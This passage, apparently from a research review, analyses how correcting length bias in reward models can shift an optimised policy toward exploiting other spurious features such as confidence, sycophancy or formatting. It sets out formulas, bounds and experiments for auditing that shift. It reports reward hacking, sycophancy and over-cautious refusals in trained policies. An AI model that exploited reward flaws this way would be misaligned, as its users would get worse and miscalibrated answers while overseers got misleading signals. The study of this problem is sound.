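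### A case with an exact solution

The outcomes can be worked out exactly when every feature follows a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum. Let L, C and Q be the length, confidence and accuracy of a response, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The reward model's score and the true reward are

r = aL + bC + wQ

R = wQ

Length and confidence are therefore both spurious. Under the reference policy, length has correlation ρ with confidence and σ with accuracy (σ here is not the sigmoid function), and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

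The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β). Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a weighted sum moves its mean and leaves its spread alone. If Σ is the matrix of correlations and c the list of weights, the new mean is Σc/β. For the three features, this gives

- **Length:** (a + ρb + σw)/β
- **Confidence:** (b + ρa)/β
- **Accuracy:** (w + σa)/β

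Correcting for length sets a to zero. Average confidence becomes b/β and average accuracy becomes w/β, so the changes are

ΔC = −ρa/β

ΔJ = −σaw/β

The second formula has an extra w because true reward is w times accuracy. The table uses a = b = w = 1, β = 4, ρ = −0.5 and σ = 0.3.

| Average level | Before correction | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.200 | −0.050 | −0.250 |
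| Confidence | 0.125 | 0.250 | +0.125 |
| Accuracy (equal to true reward) | 0.325 | 0.250 | −0.075 |

Removing the length bonus doubles the policy's confidence, although the reward model's bonus for confidence is unchanged. In this example, longer answers tend to be less confident because caveats add words. Until it was removed, the length bonus therefore reduced confidence by 0.125, half of what the confidence bonus would have produced alone. Accuracy falls because longer answers also tend to be more accurate, and the reward model no longer favours length.

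Some evidence suggests that real features are linked in this way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people describing personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward for length would therefore tend to discourage this kind of sycophancy. When the models had to answer with one word, their verdicts had no reliable link with length.

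Researchers had already seen something similar in image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023), cited in the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), found that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increases its dependence on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) attributes the effect in a simple linear model to the loss of accidental support. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to the object it should recognise, 1.5 to the background and 1 to a second object nearby. When only the background is misleading, the right answer wins by 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. If training removes the classifier's dependence on the nearby object, the right answer loses by 0.5. The background's weight has not changed, but the nearby object no longer helps to offset it. In Alavi's model, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images never falls as training removes more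 shortcuts. The language-model example has no such guarantee, since average true reward can fall.

### What the labels leave out

The formula gives the same size of drift whether ρ is positive or negative, and any change in a spurious feature counts as redirection under the classification. Suppose ρ is +0.5 in the example, so that longer answers are more confident. Correcting for length then lowers average confidence from 0.375 to 0.250, and true reward still falls by 0.075. This also counts as harmful substitution, even though the policy now exploits both spurious features less than before.

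Lamparth and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with 100,000 preference comparisons per run and 50 runs per setting. The reward in these simulations also curves with length, which makes the changes a quarter larger in most settings. The measured outcome matched the predicted label every time. But in all three settings labelled as substitution, length and the second feature are positively correlated, and the second feature falls by about 0.15. It rises in only one of the eight settings, where true reward also rises and the label is contaminated success. The results table therefore has no case in which a policy moves towards a second spurious feature without an increase in true reward. Such cases exist in the theory, since the paper's map of outcomes includes negative correlations, and the training run with the length penalty produced one.

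A developer needs to know whether confidence rose or fell because the remedies differ. If it rose, the developer might correct for confidence as well. If it fell along with length and accuracy, the length correction was probably too strong, and a second correction would not recover the lost accuracy. A fall would be the sign of exploitation for a feature that the reward model penalises, such as hedging.

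The starting level also matters, because b does not appear in the formula for drift. If the reward model did not reward confidence, the correction in the original example would still raise confidence by 0.125, from −0.125 to zero, but this would only return the policy to the reference policy's level. A report should therefore give the average confidence under the reference policy alongside the averages before and after correction.

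The loss of true reward in this example comes from σ, the link between length and accuracy, not from the drift. If ρ were zero, the loss would still be 0.075, but the label would be overcorrection instead of substitution. If confidence were itself harmful, perhaps because it misled users, true reward would depend on it, so it would no longer be spurious under the paper's definition. The rise in confidence would then not affect the classification, and the label would again be overcorrection.

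### When the amount of optimisation stays fixed

The formulas hold β constant, so removing a term from the reward also reduces the total incentive to depart from the reference policy. If length were unrelated to confidence and accuracy, correcting for length would leave both unchanged. Best-of-N sampling differs because it selects just as strongly when the scores vary less.

With normally distributed scores, the winner of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each feature rises by that amount times its correlation with the score. Suppose length, confidence and accuracy are unrelated and equally weighted. Each then has a correlation of 1/√3 with the original score, so each rises by 1.02. The correction removes length from the score, which strengthens selection on the other two features. Their correlations with the score increase to 1/√2, and each now rises by 1.25.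 Accuracy gains as much as confidence does, so this is a contaminated success. With the correlations from the earlier table, the rise in confidence grows from 0.55 to 1.25, while the rise in accuracy shrinks from 1.42 to 1.25.

The same effect can occur in reinforcement learning if the training software rescales the scores to a standard spread, as it commonly does. Rescaling after the correction magnifies whatever remains in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction, so that readers can distinguish this effect from the one caused by correlated features. They also show that a correction can increase the spread if the length term had been offsetting the others.

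### Four reference policies

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark limited to the audit distribution can, in general, detect substitution without training a policy. Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one audit distribution, in which all three features are unrelated, and changes only the reference policy. The table gives the results for a = b = w = 1 and β = 4.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
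|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score, including ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and the linear reliance itself, is the same in all four rows because the responses, the features and both versions of the reward are the same. The missing information is which features go together in the policy's own writing, so adding more test questions, measuring more features or even giving the benchmark the true reward of every audit response would not help.

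The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often audits mislead in practice. It also suggests an easy precaution. An auditor can sample responses from the reference policy and measure how length correlates with confidence, which requires no human preferences. Estimating the correlation with true reward takes more work because somebody has to judge the responses.

The proof assumes that the audit responses don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and β is known, the auditor can weight each response by exp(r/β) and by exp(r′/β) to estimate the averages under the two optimised policies. This works only when optimisation is mild. For the original reward in the exact example, 10,000 weighted responses are as informative as about 8,500 sampled directly from the optimised policy when β is 4, and about 740 when β is 1. When β is 0.5, they are less informative than a single direct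 sample, because the optimised policy mostly produces responses that the reference policy almost never does.

The choice of audit distribution can also change the correction. When the reward curves with length, the estimated weight depends on how long the audit responses are. In one simulation, the weight was 1.0 on responses of average length and −1.4 on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Subtracting the negative weight added a bonus for length. With the same reward model and reference policy, the correction using the first weight lowered true reward by 0.10, while the correction using the second raised it by 0.14.

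### What it takes to tell the outcomes apart

A second theorem shows that an evaluation can identify the outcome if it also includes the responses of the two optimised policies. The outcomes are defined by ΔJ and the drifts, so measuring those averages is enough to tell which one occurred. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation because it does not depend on how the developers produced the second policy.

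The theorem assumes that the average true reward under each policy and a correct list of spurious features are known, but an auditor seldom has either. People or a stronger judge have to estimate the true reward on new responses. If the list covers only length, confidence and sycophancy, for example, the auditor will record no drift when a policy shifts towards condescension. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a broad evaluation can establish only "no substitution within the measured panel".

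Sampling error complicates the lookup because measured drift is almost never exactly zero. They therefore ignore changes smaller than a margin based on the standard error. They do not adjust this margin for the number of features because they prefer false alarms to missed substitutions. Averages can also hide a change. If half the answers became more confident and half less, the measured drift in confidence could be zero.

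### Consequences for sensitivity bounds

Robustness values and limits on Γ are calculated from a fixed set of preference pairs, so they too would be identical for all four reference policies. A high or low robustness value for correctness is therefore not enough to predict whether a policy trained on the resulting reward will become more accurate or exploit the hidden feature.

A feature that explains very little of the variance in audit scores can dominate after optimisation. Suppose a stock phrase adds 2 points to the score but appears in only 1 per cent of audit responses. If the variance of the scores is 4, the phrase explains about 1 per cent of it, which would count as negligible by most benchmarks. Suppose also that the reference policy uses the phrase in 10 per cent of its responses, independently of everything else that affects the score. With β at 0.5, optimisation multiplies the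 odds of the phrase by e⁴, or about 55, so it appears in 86 per cent of the optimised policy's responses.

### A limit on how far any feature can move

An auditor can still bound the drift in unmeasured features using the distance between the optimised policy and the reference policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives such a bound for rewards, and the argument applies equally to any numerical feature f of a response.

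It starts from a general inequality for the KL divergence. For any function h of a response,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(h)]

Let m be the average of f under the reference policy, and set h = λ(f − m) for some positive number λ. Suppose also that f is sub-Gaussian with scale s, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The last term is then at most λ²s²/2. Dividing both sides by λ gives

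E_π[f] − m ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/s, so

E_π[f] − m ≤ s · √(2·KL)

Applying the argument to −f gives the same limit on how far f can fall. Neither the reward model nor the correction appears in the result, so it holds whatever the policy is exploiting.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence for best-of-N sampling is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula many earlier papers had treated as exact. The true divergence can be much smaller when the policy has few distinct responses. With two equally likely responses, it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The last column of the table gives the actual rise in a normally distributed feature that alone determines the score.

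| N | Largest KL divergence | Largest shift, in units of s | Shift if the feature is the whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Best-of-16 selection can move a sub-Gaussian feature's average at most about 1.9 times the feature's scale from its average under the reference policy. Selection can come close to this limit. The limit applies separately to the policies before and after a correction, so the feature's average could in principle differ between them by up to 3.8 times its scale. The limit also applies to true reward, whose average can fall at most 1.9 times its own scale below its average under the reference policy.

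The limit is less useful after reinforcement learning, which often moves a policy further from its starting point. A divergence of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over a 200-token response, which raises the limit to 4.5 times the scale s. The limit is also weaker for features with heavier tails. For a class with somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. If that term's constant equals s, the limit for best-of-16 doubles to about 3.8 times s.

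For features that are either present or absent, s can be as large as ½, which allows a shift of 96 percentage points and rules out almost nothing. Counting gives a tighter bound for rare features. Best-of-16 can select a response with the feature only if at least one of the 16 draws has it. If the reference policy produces the feature in 1 per cent of its responses to a prompt, best-of-16 selects a response with it at most 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent, of the time, however highly the reward model scores it.

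## Testing a corrected reward by optimising against it

Bounds on drift are often too loose to show whether a correction worked. An auditor with the resources should therefore optimise a policy against the corrected reward and examine what the policy writes. Benchmark accuracy is only a partial substitute for this test. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

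### Choosing the features and the training runs

Before any training, the auditor writes down which features to track, because with enough features, some will appear to drift by chance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest adding formatting and hedging. An automated search can find more features for a particular reward model, but the auditor then has to measure them in the policy's own responses. A program can easily count words and headers, but confidence and sycophancy take more effort to track because they need test questions or a judge.

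The auditor then optimises one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, with the same prompts, settings and reference policy. If the auditor compared the second policy only with the reference policy, they would credit the correction with changes that any training against this reward model would cause. The outcome can depend on the reference policy, so the auditor repeats the comparison with a second reference policy from a different model family. With two rewards, two reference policies and four random seeds, this takes 16 training runs.

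Best-of-N sampling takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. Both rewards can score the same N responses to each prompt, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. Always taking the top response corresponds to a β close to zero. Sampling responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead approaches the optimal policy for a given β as N grows. Neither version can select responses the reference policy almost never produces, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually make a rare habit common. It is sensible to screen corrections with best-of-N and reserve training runs for those that pass.

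### Measuring true reward

Suppose a reward model learned from human judges to favour confident answers. If the auditor asks similar judges to compare the two optimised policies, the judges may prefer the more confident one, and harmful drift will look like an improvement.

AI judges have the same problem. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that differed in only one feature. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time, and the version with a link or emoji 87 per cent of the time in each case. If a length correction led a policy to use more formatting instead, this judge would probably reward the change. Controlling for length afterwards helps only partly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23 to 29 per cent depending on how long it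 was told to make its responses.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem, because the tone of an explanation doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Examples are mathematics problems with a final number, factual questions with a reference answer, and programming tasks with a set of tests. However, accuracy on such tasks is weak evidence about the quality of advice or explanations. For open-ended responses, the auditor could ask experts to check individual claims without showing them the rest of the text.

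### Reward scale and error bands

The optimised policy depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, so the auditor should report the scores' standard deviation on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction.

Correcting a bias can greatly change the scale of a reward model's scores. When Fein and colleagues removed one model's aversion to hedging, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 89.4 to 89.3 per cent, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell from 20.2 to 5.2 points. With the KL penalty weight β unchanged, a policy would have about a quarter of the incentive to prefer the chosen kind of response. Training another policy on scores rescaled to their original spread would separate the effect of the smaller gap from the effect of removing the bias, but it would require more runs.

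If true reward falls, Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction, such as subtracting half of the estimated length bonus. Each version needs its own run. If any of them gives a better policy than the original reward does, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, the correction is probably removing something useful.

Finally, the auditor must choose how large a change counts as drift. Lamparth and colleagues use a band of about two standard errors around zero. The standard errors must include variation between training runs as well as between test questions. A drift inside the band may still be real, so the auditor can claim that a feature did not drift only if the whole confidence interval falls within a margin fixed in advance and too small to matter.

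### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested the simplest correction, a length penalty, in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using Skywork-V2-8B, which favours triple spaces, as the reward model. Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback.

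They then tested the policies' knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against reference answers. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

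| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, the responses were shorter, but the policy was more confident, less accurate and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. An auditor who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this damage and approved the correction.

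The gap between average confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA widened by 19 points, of which 15 came from a fall in accuracy and 4 from a rise in confidence. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 of 29 to 52 per cent. Testing on 1,000 questions accounts for an error of only about 3 points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the four training runs. Training with more seeds would therefore narrow the interval much more than testing on more questions.

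Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, where the policy exploited confidence once length was penalised. Alternatively, the shorter answers may have lost useful reasoning. The stable MMLU score suggests that the policy had not become less capable in general, but each MMLU answer is a single letter, so the exam is a poor test of what written reasoning contributes. However, the 15-point fall on TriviaQA is hard to explain by lost reasoning, because recalling a fact such as who wrote a novel seldom takes much written reasoning.

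The penalised policy may also have refused to answer more often, but Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They think an increase is unlikely, partly because no rescaling of the stated confidence could undo the falls in accuracy and AUROC. That argument shows that the policy didn't only change how it expresses confidence, but it doesn't rule out more refusals, since a refusal marked as wrong lowers accuracy and can lower AUROC. They also cite Miao and colleagues, who saw over-cautious refusals in other models trained with the same kind of penalty.

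Several tests could separate these explanations. Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers of the same length to the same prompt. An auditor could also count refusals, or ask the penalised policy to reason at length before answering and see whether its accuracy recovers. The most direct test would be to repeat the training after removing the reward model's preference for confidence. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that a check on length would miss, though it covers only one policy trained with one reward model. The cause of the lost accuracy is still unknown.

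### Two kinds of sycophancy

The table shows no clear change in sycophancy, although the intervals extend about 6 points either way, so a moderate change is still possible. A length penalty might be expected to increase sycophancy, because responses that sided with the person at fault were shorter in Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of 14,375 responses about personal conflicts.

That link is less certain than its narrow interval, 109 to 140 characters, suggests. The difference falls from about 125 to 73 characters when the analysis adjusts for the model but not the prompt, and it has the expected direction in only six of the eight models. An AI judge decided which responses took the person's side, and its labels matched the models' separate one-word verdicts 72 per cent of the time. The difference in length may arise partly because criticising someone takes extra words.

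The training experiment measured whether the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it. It did not test whether the penalty made the policy more likely to take a user's side in a conflict. An auditor who tracks sycophancy should specify which behaviour the term refers to.

### Removing biases inside five reward models

If a policy gains from sounding confident, its reward model must favour confidence. Fein and colleagues tested this in Skywork-V2-8B and four other reward models: two Skywork models based on Qwen, one from AllenAI, and an older one called DeBERTa. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to benchmark questions. With this hedge, the rate at which correct answers beat incorrect ones fell by 23 percentage points on average and by 27 for Skywork-V2-8B. This supports the first step in the explanation for the GRPO result, although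 a hedging phrase is not the same as a stated probability.

Their correction changes the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers h from which it computes the score. They average h over answers with the hedge and over answers without it, and scale the difference to length one to get a direction p. They then remove some or all of that direction:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

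Setting α to 1 removes it completely. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer was then between −4 and 2 points for every reward model. On questions they had ranked correctly, the models still usually scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged one.

The right strength for removing a bias direction depends on the reward model. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version scored highest. They measured the correlation between the highest-scoring confidence level and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation for Skywork-V2-8B at 0.35.

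The length test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each reward model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480 words). The table shows how often each model ranked the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
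| AllenAI-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it strongly favoured padded answers. The four newer models are biased against padding. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length, but did not test this by retraining a model on uncurated data. On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rise with length. A language model wrote the padded answers in a single rewrite, so clumsy rewriting may explain part of the gap.

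Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models, but little of it for Skywork-V2-8B. Removing directions for an answer's position in a list also reduced position bias in some reward models.

The method worked poorly on sycophancy. The reward model favoured agreement between 24 and 63 per cent of the time when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise get right. Removing a direction for agreement tended to reduce agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On the BigBench questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B went along with wrong suggestions from 37 to 16 per cent, but it also reduced the share of the model's own mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed from 57 to 17 per cent.

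Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant. The correlation between scores and how closely a text resembled one model's style averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37. The evidence for resistance is weaker here because, in a separate check, removing one direction left a simple classifier almost unable to detect style in four of the five reward models, much as it did for hedging.

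The corrections had little effect on overall accuracy. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered the average RewardBench 2 score from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues tested whether any loss was smaller than 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the five best models on the leaderboard.

### Two corrections under best-of-N selection

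Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test both the removal of the length direction and LOESS calibration, which subtracts a fitted length trend from the scores. Fein and colleagues report the same results, and the two papers share authors, so this counts as one experiment. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, and each reward model picked one response before correction and one after. The researchers fitted the corrections on a separate set.

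As designed, LOESS calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across the pooled AlpacaEval responses, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare each corrected reward model's picks with those of the original, so 50 per cent means no change.

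| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | With LOESS | With direction removed | Win rate, LOESS | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

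After LOESS calibration, three reward models that had favoured longer answers to a prompt favoured shorter ones. Removing the length direction brought all five models' length correlations closer to zero and improved four of the five win rates. The exception was AllenAI-8B, whose picks became worse even though its correlation nearly vanished, so a length correlation near zero is not enough to predict whether a model's picks will improve.

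GSM8K answers can be checked, so accuracy on them provides a measure of true reward. LOESS calibration lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-8B's picks from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent and changed the other models' accuracy by less than a percentage point. Removing the length direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent and left the rest almost unchanged. Neither paper gives error bands for these accuracies.

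The results are less damaging to LOESS calibration than the pooled and within-prompt correlations might suggest. Its win rates are all within 2 points of parity, and the researchers used one default setting instead of tuning it for each reward model. Lamparth and colleagues report that in the method's original tests, policies trained on calibrated scores had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than policies trained on the original scores. Nobody measured confidence or other off-target features in the best-of-N picks, so either overcorrection or substitution could explain the cases where quality fell.

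### Formatting under optimisation

Formatting is worth tracking because a policy can change it without improving an answer, and a reward model can learn to prefer it from a small amount of data. Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on responses that differed only in formatting. The model chose the bold version 57.5 per cent of the time and the list version 51 per cent. Adding pairs in which the bold version won, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, raised the rate for bold to 88 per cent. The same amount of data favouring lists raised the rate for lists to 77.5 per cent.

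They then used such reward models to rank five Llama-3-8B-it responses to each prompt, and trained the policy on the best and worst of each five with direct preference optimisation. The policy already used bold text and lists often, and training with the biased reward models made it use them even more. A few biased pairs can therefore affect the finished policy, so deleting the formatted examples someone has noticed offers little protection if a few remain.

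Zhang and colleagues also tested a published correction, the NCSOFT reward model, which developers built from FsfairX to remove several biases but not formatting bias. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent. Retraining can change many preferences at once, so these figures do not establish that removing the other biases caused the rise, but they illustrate why an auditor should test features that the correction did not target.

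### Corrections that improved the policy

Some corrections have produced better policies. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that people want long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Like ODIN, their reward model scores quality and length separately, but it then adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

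Here q is the quality score, l is the length score and w is the weight. On WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between answers to questions, this reward model predicted 63.2 per cent of people's choices, compared with 62.2 per cent for an uncorrected one. Balancing the data for length gave 59.1 per cent and ODIN gave 57.9.

The prompt-dependent weight also did best after reinforcement learning, when GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

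| Correction | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-dependent weight | 37% | 35% | 28% | 228 |
| ODIN | 28% | 41% | 31% | 206 |
| Balanced data | 25% | 30% | 45% | 125 |

The uncorrected policy's answers averaged 261 tokens. The adaptive correction shortened answers less than the other two but improved them more, as one would expect if length sometimes carries real information. It won more often than it lost, both on questions where people had chosen the longer answer and on the rest. However, Bu and colleagues did not measure confidence or formatting, and GPT-4o may share the reward model's preferences.

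Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Shen and colleagues in which human judges preferred a length-corrected policy to the uncorrected one, giving it a win rate of 57 per cent with ties counted as half. Its responses were also shorter in all six configurations tested. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on rewritten examples and raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent. They also found that refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 0.7 percentage points under best-of-N selection. This is some evidence against a large shift towards refusing, but the refusal check does not test for changes in confidence or sycophancy.

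These studies are part of Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 works on correcting reward biases. In five, at least one reported or re-tested setting had lower true reward after a correction. Two of those five are in this group because of the best-of-N experiment, and Bu and colleagues' paper is in it because of its balanced-data comparison. Twelve others report better policies, and the remaining 13 do not isolate or measure the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 reports enough about other spurious features to rule out substitution, and none measures confidence in the optimised policy's responses.

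The survey is evidence that measurements are missing, but the successful corrections may well have caused no harmful drift. Both sides' claims call for caution, because most of the favourable results come from the methods' developers, and Lamparth and colleagues are arguing that corrections can fail unnoticed. Some of the survey's classifications also depend on judgement. In a summarisation task, for example, Park and colleagues found that a length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56 to 45 per cent. They described the change as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

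Studies can also reach conflicting results because they test a correction differently. ODIN's developers found that it produced better policies than an uncorrected reward model when responses were the same length. Bu and colleagues found no advantage, but they compared policies after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's answers were 55 tokens shorter. To choose between corrections, a developer would need to know how each performs at the intended response length when training starts from the intended reference policy.
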